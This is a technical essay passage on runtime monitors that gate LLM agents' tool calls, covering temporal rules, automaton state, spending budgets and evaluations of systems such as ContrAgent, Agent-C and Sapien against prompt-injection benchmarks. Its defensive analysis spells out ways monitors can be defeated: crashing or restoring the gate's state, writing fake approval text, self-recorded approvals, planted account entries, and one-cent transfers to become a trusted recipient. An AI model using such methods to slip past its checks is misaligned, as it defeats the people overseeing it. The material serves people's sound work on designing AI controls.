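A monitor that can only block actions can't force an agent to act. In Schneider's example, a customer has paid for a service. The monitor can forbid the seller to do anything except deliver it, but the seller can still stop without delivering.

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, leave the verdict on such duties open. Their system checks an agent's tool calls, both live and in recorded runs. If a rule requires a response to every request, the duty stays pending after a request, and the live gate blocks an action only if it would make a violation permanent. If the session ends without a response, the system records a failure, but it is then too late to block anything. They show that the live and recorded verdicts agree when the agent's obligation is a safety property and the rule's assumptions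 about the agent's surroundings hold.

A deadline can turn a duty into a safety property. If the agent must respond to a customer within ten actions, the gate can allow nine other actions and then block everything except the response. This puts some pressure on the agent to respond, but the agent can still stop acting. If it does, the customer gets no response, yet the agent has kept to the rule because it never took a tenth action without responding.

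Rules that compare several runs raise a different problem, because the log covers only one run. Suppose an agent reads a confidential file on whether its company is about to go bankrupt. A supplier then asks whether to expect an order next month, and the agent answers "yes". Whether the answer leaks anything depends on what the agent would have answered if the file had contained the opposite. Schneider concludes that no monitor of the kind he studied can exactly enforce the rule that information must not flow from the file to the answer. He and Michael Clarkson later called rules about sets of runs "hyperproperties". Ligatti and colleagues gave another example of such a rule in 2005. No single key can break the rule that encryption keys must be evenly distributed over all possible keys.

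A monitor can enforce a stricter rule in place of a hyperproperty. The three-state automaton does this by blocking every unapproved message after the agent has read confidential data, so no such message can carry the data out. The stricter rule also causes more false blocks.

A limit on what six sessions may send in total also relates several runs, but all of these runs took place, so a service can join them into one longer history. The limit is then an ordinary safety property of that history. Joining sessions doesn't help with information flow, because checking it requires a comparison with a run in which the file had different contents, and that run never happened.

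### Keeping a safe way to finish

A monitor can cause harm by halting a run partway through a task. Suppose a gate lets an agent make at most three configuration changes in a session. The agent replaces the password of a database that three programs use, and then has to give each program the new password, which makes four changes in total. The gate blocks the fourth, so the third program can no longer reach the database, even though the session never exceeded the limit.

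The second part of Schneider's argument covers this case. Because a run might stop at any moment, the monitor may let it reach only points where stopping is acceptable. "Never leave the passwords half-changed" isn't a safety property, since finishing the job repairs the violation. A monitor that can only halt the run must therefore prevent the operation from starting or accept the risk that the operation will stop halfway.

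So the gate needs a stronger test than whether the next action is within the limit. Let *h* be the history and *a* the proposed action. The gate should allow *a* only if it has some continuation *w* such that the rule permits every step of *w* and stopping after *h*, *a* and *w* is acceptable. In the example, the gate would allow the first change, because the agent could still restore the old password, for a total of two changes. It would refuse the second, which gives the new password to one of the programs, because finishing or undoing would then take two more changes and the limit leaves only one. After the refusal, the agent can still restore the old password, which lets all three programs reach the database again.

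The continuation must also work in practice. If a step needs a human's approval, the continuation fails when the human says no. A cautious gate counts only steps that don't depend on anyone else's cooperation, and reserves enough of the limit to carry them out.

In an example from Ligatti and colleagues' 2003 paper, dropping an action works better than halting the program. Programs acquire a resource, use it up to twice and release it, and the operator wants to limit them to one use. If the monitor halts a program at its second use, the program never releases the resource. If the monitor drops the second use instead, the program continues and releases the resource at the end, as every program in the example is certain to do. An AI agent isn't certain to finish in this way. However, the operator can put the whole password change into one tool that either completes it or restores the old settings.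 The gate then has only one action to check, and the agent can't stop halfway.

### When two histories can share a state

The monitor's state summarizes the history, and different histories can share a state. The monitor can safely merge two histories into one state only if every continuation should get the same verdict after both. If some continuation is harmless after one history and harmful after the other, a monitor that has merged them will either block it when it is harmless or allow it when it is harmful.

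In the three-state automaton, "read" and "read, approve, send" both end in Restricted. They can share a state because the rule treats them alike from then on. But "read, approve" and "approve, read" need separate states, because the agent may send a message after the first and not after the second.

The same test shows that the automaton needs all three states. Only Restricted blocks the next message. Clean and Approved both allow it, but only Clean allows a second. Any monitor that enforces this rule exactly must therefore distinguish at least three kinds of history.

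Rules differ greatly in how many histories a monitor must distinguish to enforce them. A memory of *n* bits can distinguish 2ⁿ cases. The table gives the memory that a simple design needs for each rule, in increasing order.

| What the monitor keeps | Rule that needs it | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| A flag | Empty the folder only if there is a fresh backup | 1 bit |
| A counter | Send at most $5,000, in whole dollars | 13 bits |
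| A set of items | Copy at most 30 different pages of a 300-page book | 300 bits |
| An ordered list | Undo up to 1,000 changes, of 50 kinds, in reverse order | About 5,600 bits |
| A full transcript | Stop when 50,000 words of conversation suggest a harmful purpose | About 2.4 million bits |

The counter needs 13 bits because it has 5,001 possible values and 12 bits can distinguish only 4,096. The set needs one bit for each page. A monitor needs a transcript when nobody can specify in advance which details will matter, for example when it has to recognise the pieces of a harmful task without a list of them.

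Some safety properties can't be enforced with any fixed amount of memory. Schneider's example is a rule that a variable must always equal the sum of all its earlier values, because that sum can grow without limit. He expected rules in real systems to need little memory, and flags and counters do need little, even at a large scale. Counters for ten million accounts, at 13 bits each, take up about 16 megabytes. Ten million transcripts of 50,000 words each would take up about three terabytes. That is still cheap to store, but rereading 50,000 words before each action takes far more computation than checking a counter. Xiao and colleagues' system for agents keeps a session state made up of a list of events, a set of named facts (such as who the caller is or where a document came from) and a group of counters.

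### Keeping the events but not their order

Fong (2004), in *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, studied monitors that record which events have occurred but not their order. These monitors can enforce several well-known rules, including the Chinese Wall, which bars a consultant who has seen one company's files from seeing those of its competitors. Another rule classifies programs by what they have done so far. A program that has opened a network connection counts as a browser and may no longer read the user's files.

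Fong proved that such monitors can't enforce every safety property. Take four events, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and a rule that permits only the sequences *abcd* and *badc* and their beginnings. The monitor stores the same set, {*a*, *b*}, after *ab* and after *ba*, but it has to allow *c* after *ab* and *d* after *ba*. Since it can't tell the two cases apart, it allows both events in both cases, and so permits the forbidden sequence *abdc*. It can't enforce the approval rule for the same reason, because "read, approve" and "approve, read" contain the same events.

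These monitors can enforce more rules if they can erase events. Fong's original monitor never removes anything from its set. If a monitor erases "approve" each time the agent reads confidential data or sends a message, it can enforce the approval rule by allowing a message only if its set doesn't contain "read" or does contain "approve". But no way of erasing events lets a monitor enforce every rule. With two kinds of event, there are eight possible histories of length three but only four possible sets, so the monitor must end up with the same set after some different histories. It therefore can't enforce a rule that treats all eight histories differently, and Fong constructs such a rule.

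The result depends on what counts as an event. If each event includes its position in the run, the set also records the order of events. The monitor can then enforce anything that a monitor with the full history can, but its set is effectively a transcript of the run.

### What a monitor loses when it drops old state

A monitor that deletes old records can no longer tell some histories apart, so its designer has to choose what it should assume about the deleted part. Suppose a monitor requires approval for any message sent after the agent reads a confidential file, but keeps only the agent's last 100 actions. If it treats older actions as harmless, an agent can read the file, take 100 trivial actions, and then send a message without approval. If it assumes the worst about older actions, it will eventually require approval for every message a long-running agent sends.

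The monitor can avoid this choice by updating its summary before it deletes the records. When the agent reads the file, the monitor sets a flag and no longer needs the entry itself. By the merging condition, the flag is enough to enforce the rule as long as the rule stays the same. But if the company later adopts a rule that treats salary files differently from customer files, the old flag won't show which kind the agent read. A company that expects its rules to change therefore has a reason to keep the full history, even though its present rules need only a few bits.

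State can also disappear when work passes from one program to another. Fong analyses stack inspection, a check used in Java that looks at which functions are running. It can't enforce "never do *b* after *a*", because function *a* leaves no trace on the stack once it has finished. An AI agent can cause the same problem by using a helper agent. If the helper reads the confidential file, returns a summary and shuts down, and the monitor then deletes the helper's record, the main agent's history won't show that the file was read. Galletta's monitors can keep a separate state for each process, and the guarantees assume that attackers don't spread the steps of an attack over several processes. With agents this can happen without an attacker, since they routinely delegate parts of a task. The flag marking that the file was read has to pass to the main agent with the summary.

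### Restarts, crashes and tampering

If a monitor restarts in its starting state, it loses its record of what the agent has done. In the three-state automaton, a restart would turn Restricted into Clean, so an agent that can crash the gate could clear the flag whenever it liked. The gate therefore has to save its state somewhere that survives a restart. If the state is lost anyway, the gate can start in Restricted, or treat a budget as already used up, though this causes false blocks until a human has checked.

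To enforce the limit despite crashes, the gate also has to save the new total before it lets a transfer through. Suppose it lets a $900 transfer through first and crashes before adding the $900 to the total. The money has gone but the total doesn't include it, so repeated crashes could let out any amount. If the gate adds the $900 first, a crash before the transfer leaves the total $900 too high. This can block a later transfer that is within the limit, but the agent can never exceed the limit.

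Even if nothing crashes, simultaneous actions can take an agent past a limit that a counter is meant to enforce. Suppose the agent has sent $3,600 of a $5,000 limit and proposes two $900 transfers at once. If the gate checks both against the old total, each would bring it to $4,500, so both pass and the agent has sent $5,400. To prevent this, the gate has to check and update the total in one indivisible step. Galletta's proofs assume that updates are indivisible and that a change of rules never leaves a monitor half-configured.

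Finally, the agent must not be able to alter the state. Schneider requires that the program can't write to the automaton's variables or table, and that the automaton receives a correct and complete account of the program's actions. If the agent can run commands on the machine that stores the gate's files, the first condition may not hold. The agent could also replace the file with an older copy, which would restore budget it had already used.

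A monitor that uses the conversation as its memory is easier for the agent to manipulate, because the agent writes part of that conversation. If the monitor looks for the words "the manager has approved this", the agent can write them itself. The approval has to reach the monitor through a channel that only the manager can use.

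## Writing rules over an agent's past actions

Companies write policies in ordinary language, such as "a manager must approve a refund before the agent issues it, and no refund may exceed $42". A gate can enforce that policy only after someone translates it into a formula over the agent's tool calls. Recent systems check such formulas reliably, some in under a millisecond per call. Mistakes are more likely to come from the formula, which may not match the policy, or from the log, which may lack the facts needed to check the formula.

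### From a sentence to a formula

In ContrAgent, the system that Xiao and colleagues built, the first step in writing a rule is to choose facts that a program can test without judgment. ContrAgent has a fixed vocabulary of such tests, including whether the agent is calling a particular tool, whether a tool's result contains certain text, and how many times the agent has called a tool. The refund policy needs three facts. *Refund* is true when the agent calls the refund tool, *amount* is the number in that call, and *approval* is true when the approval tool reports that a manager has said yes.

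The second step is to join these facts with temporal operators, which specify when a fact must hold. "Always", written G, means at every step. "Until", written U, means that one fact holds at every step before another becomes true. Together they can express "before", because "approval before any refund" is the same as "no refund until approval". The policy becomes

(not *refund* U *approval*) and G(*refund* → *amount* ≤ 42)

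Writing the formula forces some choices that the sentence left open. The standard "until" also requires the approval to happen eventually, so a session in which a customer only asks about opening hours would violate the rule. Xiao and colleagues' example refund rule uses this "until", but another of their rules avoids the problem by adding "or the agent never issues a refund".

The formula also lets one approval cover any number of refunds, so the agent could pay ten refunds of $42 after a single yes. If the company meant one approval per refund, the formula has to say so. (A cap on the total would need a budget.)

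The third step is to check the rules against each other. ContrAgent tests whether all of a company's rules can hold at once, and if they can't, it reports the smallest sets of rules that conflict.

Finally, ContrAgent turns each formula into an automaton, like the three-state one for confidential data, and places it in front of the tools. The table shows the refund rule applied over one session.

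| What happens | Verdict | What remains of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The session starts | | No refund until approval, and every refund at most $42 |
| The agent looks up the order | Allow | Unchanged |
| The agent proposes a $30 refund | Block | Unchanged |
| The agent asks for approval, and the manager says yes | Allow | Every refund at most $42 |
| The agent proposes a $50 refund | Block | Unchanged |
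| The agent proposes a $42 refund | Allow | Unchanged |

When ContrAgent blocks a call, it removes the call from the monitored history, so a blocked refund doesn't count as a refund. It then tells the agent which rule the call broke and, where possible, which action to take first.

### Why a longer history doesn't slow the check

Like any automaton, the gate stores only its current state, which here is what remains of the rule. The computation each check needs therefore depends on the rules and their tests, not on the number of earlier actions. Amounts and counts don't change this, because the automaton receives only the yes-or-no answer to a comparison such as "is the amount at most 42?"

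On a laptop with 38 to 65 rules loaded, the median check took 0.097 milliseconds in a customer-service test, and 99% of checks finished within 0.27 milliseconds. In the slowest test, the median was 0.59 milliseconds. Xiao and colleagues put a text classifier at about 50 milliseconds per call and a filter based on a language model at about 500 milliseconds.

Keeping only the remainder of the rule has a small drawback. The gate blocks an action when the remainder simplifies to "false", but simplification can miss a contradiction at first. For example, an action might leave a remainder that requires both "call the audit tool next" and "never call the audit tool". Nothing the agent does next can satisfy both, but the gate may detect this only at the agent's next action, after allowing the one that created the conflict.

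### Enforcing procedures in customer service

Xiao and colleagues tested live enforcement on SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks in seven domains, including banking and healthcare. Each domain has a procedure that permits some customer requests and forbids others. Success is the share of permitted tasks the agent completes, and safety is the share of forbidden tasks that end without the forbidden action. The agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was given 40 tasks in each domain.

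| Method | Success | Safety | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% | |
| Procedure in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| A second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.14 s |

The language-model guard was as safe as ContrAgent, but it blocked so much permitted work that the agent completed only a quarter of the permitted tasks. On tasks whose procedures had ten or more conditions, success fell to 18% with the procedure in the prompt and 6% with the language-model guard, while ContrAgent kept both success and safety at 100%.

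A weaker agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, followed a procedure in its prompt much less reliably, and safety under that method fell to 45%. ContrAgent, a gate that can block rule violations but can't make the agent more capable, kept safety at 98%, though success fell from 90% to 68%.

These results provide little evidence about the hardest step, turning plain language into rules, because SOPBench supplies each procedure as an explicit tree of conditions and Xiao and colleagues compiled their rules from those trees. The rules were also incomplete. When the researchers replayed 5,435 recorded unsafe runs from 23 models, the rules caught only 75% of them. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rules caught 55% of 95 runs.

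The researchers then gave the monitor perfectly accurate information about the most influential fact, whether the agent's main action had succeeded. Detection rose by only 0.3 percentage points, and they attribute the remaining misses to rules missing from the library. The live and recorded tests used different runs, but the gap between their results is a good reason not to treat 98% as the share of all violations that ContrAgent would catch. Two of the three researchers are also affiliated with Sponsio Labs, whose software was the starting point for ContrAgent.

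### Rejecting a call with a logic solver

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that uses a logic solver, a program that searches for a way to make a formula true. One rule allows a shop's customer-service agent to open an order only if it has already successfully looked up a customer by email and the order belongs to that customer. When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the history and uses the solver to check whether any continuation could satisfy the rules. If none could, Agent-C rejects the call.

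Some rules depend on facts that the history doesn't contain. The shop may refund a purchase only to the original payment method or to a gift card already in the customer's account, but the agent may never have seen how the customer paid. Agent-C therefore lets tool developers supply small functions that read such facts from the shop's database.

Agent-C can check calls while the model is still generating its output. If an open model writes a call that breaks a rule, Agent-C goes back to the start of the call and has the model choose again, without reprocessing the whole prompt. This requires probabilities that companies selling access to closed models don't expose, so with Claude and GPT-5, Agent-C has to wait for the complete call and then prompt the model again if it breaks a rule.

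Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark with simulated retail and airline customers. They used its 165 ordinary tasks and added 34 in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. With Agent-C, the share of runs that kept to the policy rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5.

The figures without Agent-C average over very different situations. Claude followed the policy in 93% of ordinary retail tasks but in only 4 of the 17 where the customer wanted something forbidden. In 5 of those 17, it broke the policy and carried out the harmful request. With Agent-C, neither model did so in any task.

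The agents also completed a slightly larger share of ordinary tasks within the policy. For Claude, the share rose from 76.5% to 80.5% in retail tasks and from 42% to 43.5% in airline tasks. Part of that rise may come from the scoring, since the researchers counted a finished task as a failure if the agent broke a rule along the way.

Agent-C is much slower than ContrAgent's automata. With an open model of 32 billion parameters, ordinary tasks took an average of 480 seconds with Agent-C and 333 seconds without any guard. The 480 seconds include both the solver's time and the time the model spent replacing rejected calls.

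### A new rule for each task

A fixed set of rules suits an agent with one job, such as issuing refunds. A personal assistant may pay a bill in the morning and summarise an inbox in the afternoon, and a payment that is right for the first task would be theft in the second. Sapien therefore has a language model write a stateful specification for each task before the agent starts. The model that writes it sees only the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, so an attacker can't influence it through an email or web page. (If the user asks the agent to do whatever is on a to-do list, Sapien leaves a gap in the specification and fills it after the agent has fetched the list.)

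The specification combines a pattern of permitted calls with small Python tests. For the request "pay my Acme invoice", it allows payment only to Acme, and only for an amount from an Acme invoice that the agent has already read.

Tiffany and colleagues measured security by assuming that an attacker fully controls the agent, then checking whether the specification allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of short tasks with prompt injection attacks, Sapien ruled out 93% to 95% of attacks, depending on the model. A list of allowed tools, also written for each task, ruled out 83% to 87%. The difference was larger on Toolathlon, where tasks take dozens of steps and most attacks used tools that the task itself needed. There, Sapien ruled out 65% of attacks and the list ruled out 32%.

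That comparison probably overstates the benefit of tracking history. The list names tools but doesn't limit their arguments, while Sapien can also fix arguments in advance, such as setting Acme as the recipient. A per-action rule can do this too, without tracking history. Comparing Sapien with a list that also sets fixed limits on arguments would have shown more clearly how much of the gain came from remembering earlier steps.

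Sapien blocked little legitimate work. On AgentDojo, agents completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than they did without a policy. On Toolathlon, the success rate was within 4% of the rate without a policy. Agents recovered from blocks more often in long tasks, where they resolved 84% of blocks within one retry. In short tasks, only 31% of blocked calls were followed by an allowed one. Most blocks in short tasks stopped the action that the whole task depended on, such as sending the email, so the agent had no other way to complete it.

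The main overhead is the time needed to write the specification. This took 148 seconds on average for a Toolathlon task, while checks that don't use a language model took less than a millisecond. The whole task took 679 seconds, compared with 548 without a policy. On AgentDojo's short tasks, writing the specification took about two thirds of the total time.

### Attacks that stay within the rules

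Tiffany and colleagues argue that in general no specification, in any language, can allow all appropriate runs and block all others. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a document and email the summary to Alice. The specification can require the agent to read the document first and to send the email only to Alice, but no exact test can decide whether the summary is faithful.

Sapien can ask a language model a narrow question, such as whether the email summarises the document. An attacker who fools that model still can't change the recipient, because the other tests still apply. The researchers assumed that the model could be fooled on every such question, so they counted attacks that depended on its answers as successful. These made up more than 80% of the attacks that Sapien failed to rule out on each of the two benchmarks.

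A vague request such as "Handle my inbox" gives Sapien little basis for forbidding anything. General-purpose tools are also hard to restrict. If a tool runs any Python program, its argument is the whole program, and a simple test can't determine what the program will do.

ContrAgent missed similar attacks on AgentDojo. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded runs from 22 models and blocked a consequential call if its target had come from a tool's result and was not among the legitimate targets for the task. This reduced the attack success rate from 18% to 5.3%, with a false-block rate of 0.8%. In 82% of the attacks that still succeeded, the agent made no malicious tool call. Some of these attacks only distracted it from its task, while others changed what it told the user. The rest used tool calls with legitimate argument values.

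The 5.3% also makes the method look somewhat better than it would be in practice, because the researchers took the list of legitimate targets partly from the benchmark's reference solutions. A company wouldn't have such a list. Another version reached 1.7%, but its rules came from the same attacks that the researchers tested it on.

### When the log lacks the deciding fact

The strongest objection to a figure like Agent-C's 100% is that it measures only whether the recorded history complies with the written rules. Kamath and colleagues prove that a history that complies with the rules will still comply after any call Agent-C allows. The guarantee for a whole run covers only runs that end normally. If the agent stops with a duty outstanding, Agent-C ends the run with an error. The measured 100% therefore confirms that the program works as designed, but it doesn't show that the rules are the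 right ones or that the recorded facts are true.

Some τ-bench policies require the agent to get the customer's agreement before it changes anything. To make this checkable, Kamath and colleagues gave the agent an extra tool that records the customer's approval. But the agent makes that record itself, so it could satisfy the rule without asking the customer.

*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) generalises the problem of the pupil and the teacher, whose identical histories had to get the same verdict. In Huang's example, a telephone company's agent must not restore a line after the customer's contract has ended. A gate can enforce "never restore a line after a record has shown that its contract has ended", but it can't enforce the company's actual rule if the record is out of date.

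In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) measured how much rules over past actions matter by replaying recorded runs from AgentDojo and STAC. STAC is a collection of 483 attacks, each a series of individually harmless calls followed by a harmful last step. They replayed the runs through MonPoly, an existing monitor whose language can express order, time limits and relations between data. Five general rules required earlier approval for risky actions such as deletions, payments and sending data out.

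The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks and 71.8% of the STAC attacks, but also 29.3% of AgentDojo's ordinary runs. None of the AgentDojo runs contained an approval, so the rule "no payment without an earlier approval" flagged every payment, just as a per-action rule against payments would have. In the banking tasks, the rules flagged 97% of successful attacks and 79% of ordinary runs. Two other monitors flagged exactly the same STAC attacks, so changing the monitor wouldn't have helped.

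AgentDojo runs can't contain approvals, because the user sends one message at the start and has no later chance to approve anything. In τ-bench the customer replies to the agent, and 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs contained explicit permission before the agent changed anything. The missing approvals are therefore a limitation of the attack benchmarks, not of agent logs in general.

History helped more when the logs contained the relevant facts. Kekatos and colleagues replaced the payment rule with one that flags a transfer only if the recipient hasn't appeared in earlier account data. False alarms fell from 44% to 24% of ordinary runs, while detection of banking attacks fell from 79% to 70%. Attacks therefore set off an alarm 2.9 times as often as ordinary runs did, up from 1.8 times with the original rule. That comparison included only 25 ordinary runs, but across all the models' runs the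 new rule removed 75 false alarms from 700.

The new rule was easy to defeat because the monitor treated anything formatted like an account entry as account data. An attacker could plant one line naming himself as a known recipient. Adding that line stopped the rule from flagging 94% of the banking runs it had flagged before. A similar line did the same for 99% of the runs flagged by a rule about email recipients.

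Kekatos and colleagues closed this gap by trusting a name only if it came from the result of a lookup the agent had actually made. After that, none of the planted lines worked, and the detection and false-alarm rates didn't change. But the banking rule counts past senders as known, so an attacker could get their name into a real lookup result by first sending one cent to the account.

The weak and repaired versions of the rule gave identical results on ordinary runs, so a test without an attacker couldn't have revealed the difference. Kekatos and colleagues propose logging twelve fields for each event, including the time, the source of the data, an identifier for any approval, and the state before and after the action. None of the three attack benchmarks they examined recorded times, so they could test rules such as "export data only within 24 hours of consent" only on logs they had written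 themselves.

### When the translation is wrong

Small details in how a rule is translated can make it too loose or too strict. To apply their general rules, Kekatos and colleagues sorted tools by searching their names for keywords. One keyword for approvals was "ack", which also occurs in "Slack", so the monitor counted some unrelated tools for that messaging service as approvals. After the researchers corrected this and a similar error, detection on AgentDojo rose from 61.6% to 70.1%. The corrected keywords still classified only 47 of 54 tools exactly as a person had.

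Some of Sapien's specifications were too strict and others were too loose. One strict specification required the name "London Luxury Hotel", as the user had written it, but the database had "London Luxury", so the gate blocked a legitimate booking task. Other strict ones left out a tool that the agent needed to look something up. One loose specification, for changing a payment, set which payment the agent could edit but not the new recipient. Another misspelled an argument's name, which left the real argument without any limit. Software could catch the misspelling by comparing the specification with the tool's description, but it couldn't tell that the recipient should have been set too.

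Language models can write such rules, but there is little evidence so far that they write them correctly. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate a retail policy into Agent-C's language. An agent using those rules matched the conformance and task success of one using the handwritten rules, but the test covered one small model and only ordinary customers. A missing prohibition would be more likely to matter with customers who ask for something forbidden. In ContrAgent, a language model fills in templates, and the system translates each formula back into plain language for a person to review. Xiao and colleagues leave the correctness of fully automatic translation to future work.

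A faithful translation can mislead too, because policy documents mix important rules with minor ones, so a violation isn't necessarily harmful. Still, checking the rules finds failures that an outcome score misses. Of the 456 recorded telecom runs that Huang examined, 231 failed the benchmark's outcome score, and adding a rule checker raised the number of flagged runs to 391.

When Xiao and colleagues applied 37 rules to recorded customer-service runs, Claude 3.7 completed 25% to 60% of tasks correctly in all four attempts, depending on the domain, but it broke at least one rule on every such task. Nearly all of its successful runs broke a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. With that rule excluded, Claude completed 59%, 26% and 19% of tasks in the three domains with no error or violation in any attempt. A gate enforcing all 37 rules would have treated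 a message sent in the wrong turn as seriously as a refund to the wrong person.

Before a company turns a gate on, it can find many of the rules that are too strict by replaying recorded runs and reading the cases the rules would have blocked. Rules that are too loose are harder to find, because someone has to think of the harmful run the rule should stop, and the company's records may not contain one.

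## Budgets for money, data and risk

ContrAgent enforced a refund rule that capped each refund at $42 but allowed any number of refunds after one approval. To cap the total, a gate needs a budget. Tracking a budget for money takes only simple arithmetic. Tracking one is harder for data, because answers can reveal more together than separately, and for risk, because nobody can observe how much risk a step has added.

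### Why a budget holds

Let *T* be the total the gate has recorded so far and *c*(*a*) the charge it records for action *a*. The budget rule is

allow *a* only if *T* + *c*(*a*) ≤ *B*, and then add *c*(*a*) to *T*

Let *A* be the amount that has actually left the account. The proof that *A* never exceeds *B* takes three lines:

1. *T* starts at zero and the gate raises it only to values of at most *B*, so *T* ≤ *B* at all times.
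2. The gate records each charge before the action takes effect, and no action costs more than its charge, so *A* ≤ *T* at all times.
3. Therefore *A* ≤ *T* ≤ *B*.

The proof holds whatever the agent is trying to do, but only if the gate records the full cost of each action. If each $1,000 transfer carries a $20 fee that the gate ignores, five transfers bring *T* to $5,000 while $5,100 leaves the account. Refunds can also invalidate the second line. If the gate lowers *T* when a merchant promises a refund, rather than when the money arrives, it has recorded less than the agent has spent.

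### Two agents and one budget

The first line of the proof also assumes that *T* stays the same between the check and the charge. Agents that share a budget can break this assumption, just as two simultaneous $900 transfers brought the total to $5,400 despite a $5,000 limit. The overshoot grows with the number of agents. If they have already spent $3,600 and ten of them each propose spending $900 at the same time, the total could reach $12,600.

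Checking and charging in one indivisible step prevents this, but only if all agents share one ledger. Every payment then has to wait for the ledger, and no agent can pay while it is down.

With two agents, the company could instead give each its own $2,500 budget. The agents share no counter, so they can't interfere with each other, and together they can't exceed $5,000. But each can make only two $900 transfers, for a combined total of $3,600, where the shared ledger would allow $4,500. A busy agent can also use up its budget while an idle one has spent nothing.

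### Reserving money before anyone can charge it

An action's cost is often unknown when the action starts. A hotel may charge a card days after the agent books the room, and may add a fee. The system in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) therefore reserves the most that each payment could cost. The agent attaches to each tool call a mathematical proof that the call keeps to an agreed contract, and a program called the Airlock runs the call only after checking the proof. In the paper's main example, a travel agency's agent may commit at most €2,000 of a family's money, including fees.

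To pay a merchant up to an amount *q*, the Airlock first writes an entry in a ledger with a new identifier, the payee and the limit *q*. Only then does it ask the payment provider to issue an instruction with that limit, such as a single-use virtual card. If the request times out, the Airlock retries with the same identifier, so the provider doesn't issue a second card. For every payment,

amount charged ≤ limit issued ≤ amount reserved

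Adding this up over all payments shows that the total charged is at most the total reserved, which the contract keeps within *B*.

The guarantee is that the total charged never exceeds *B* while the contract is open, whatever calls and proofs the agent submits. It also covers charges that arrive after the contract closes, as long as nobody can issue new instructions and the provider still respects the old limits.

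The first assumption about payments is that only the Airlock can request payment instructions, and that it always records the entry first and never removes or lowers it. The second is that the provider refuses any charge above an instruction's limit, including fees and retries, and any charge without an instruction. The general theorem also assumes that the proof checker is sound, that the Airlock runs as designed and starts from an accurate ledger, that its own actions between the agent's calls follow the contract, and that its models cover everything that can happen during a call. The agent must also have no way to act except through the Airlock. None of these assumptions requires the agent to be honest or competent.

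Reservation wastes some of the budget. If the agent reserves €1,000 for a hotel that charges €800, the other €200 stays reserved, because entries never shrink. If a provider lets merchants exceed a limit by some tolerance, the Airlock has to reserve that tolerance too, which can waste more of the budget.

For a plain budget, the agent only has to prove that the total reserved plus *q* is at most *B*. An ordinary gate can check that itself, so a company can use reservation without requiring proofs. Ciliberto and colleagues compare reservation to a database technique from 1986. Proofs matter more for contracts whose conditions are too complicated for a gate to decide. The team has checked its theorems by computer but hasn't yet measured whether agents can find proofs quickly enough to do useful work.

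The Airlock runs one call at a time, so two calls under the same contract can't both spend the same allowance. But the paper covers only one acting agent and leaves agents that share resources to a second paper. If other people can draw on the same account, the paper suggests reserving everything they are allowed to withdraw. For example, if a colleague is allowed to withdraw $1,000 from a $5,000 account, the agent's budget should be $4,000.

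Some costs keep growing unless someone stops them. For an agent that runs cloud computing jobs, Ciliberto and colleagues require

*b* + *rh* ≤ *B*

where *b* is the bill so far, *r* is the most the running jobs can cost per minute, and *h* is the time needed to shut them down. With a $1,000 budget, jobs that cost $6 a minute and a ten-minute shutdown, the controller must keep $60 in reserve. If it checks the bill only every five minutes, it needs another $30, so it has to act as soon as a check finds the bill above $910.

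### Budgets that refill

Resetting a budget after a fixed period turns a cap on the total into a cap on the rate. With a limit of $5,000 a day, an agent that sends $900 at a time can send $4,500 every day, which adds up to the $27,000 from the earlier example in six days.

A budget that resets at midnight also lets the agent make five transfers just before midnight and five just after, sending $9,000 within minutes. A sliding window prevents this by adding up the transfers from the previous 24 hours at every check. The monitor then has to store the time and amount of each recent transfer so that it can subtract each one from the total after 24 hours.

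Decay needs less memory because the monitor keeps only one number, a running total that shrinks over time, for instance by half each day. If the limit is $5,000, an agent that brings the total back up to the limit once a day can send $5,000 on the first day and $2,500 on each day after that, or $17,500 in six days. This is slower than $5,000 a day, but the agent can still send any amount if it has enough time.

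Only a limit that never resets can bound the total over an agent's lifetime. A company can slow the loss by combining limits over different periods. If it adds a monthly limit of $15,000 to the daily limit of $5,000, the agent can make at most 16 transfers of $900 a month, which total $14,400.

Whether a budget should refill depends on whether the harm goes away. An overloaded server recovers within minutes, so yesterday's requests needn't count today. Stolen money is still missing the next day, and a leaked medical record can't be made private again, so a daily reset makes sense for these harms only if someone reviews the day's activity before the next allowance begins.

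### How cash reporting deals with splitting

American banks have tracked daily cash totals for decades. Federal rules under the Bank Secrecy Act require a bank to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. The bank must treat several transactions as one if it knows they are by or for the same person and together exceed $10,000 in one business day. Someone who deposits $6,000 in the morning and $5,000 at another branch in the afternoon should therefore trigger a report.

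Someone who deposits $9,000 every day never triggers that rule. Congress dealt with this gap in 1986 by making it a crime to split transactions to avoid the report, which is known as structuring. Structuring can be a crime even if the money is legal.

A computer can calculate the daily total, but the crime depends on the person's purpose. A restaurant that takes in $9,000 a day and deposits it every evening can have the same deposit history as someone who is structuring. How much must be proved about the person's state of mind has been disputed. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a gambler who had split payments on a casino debt, because the prosecution hadn't proved that he knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year.

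Crossing the bank's threshold also has milder consequences than exceeding an agent's budget. The bank files a report but still takes the cash, so a low threshold does little harm to honest customers. A service that runs agents could similarly send a case to a reviewer at a low total and block the action at a higher one.

### Adding up privacy loss

The most developed theory of budgets concerns data. Suppose a hospital lets researchers ask how many patients have various conditions, and adds random noise to each answer to protect patients' privacy. An answer has ε-differential privacy if changing one patient's record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most *e*^ε. This factor is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1 and about 2.7 at ε = 1. The answer's ε is the amount of the privacy budget it uses.

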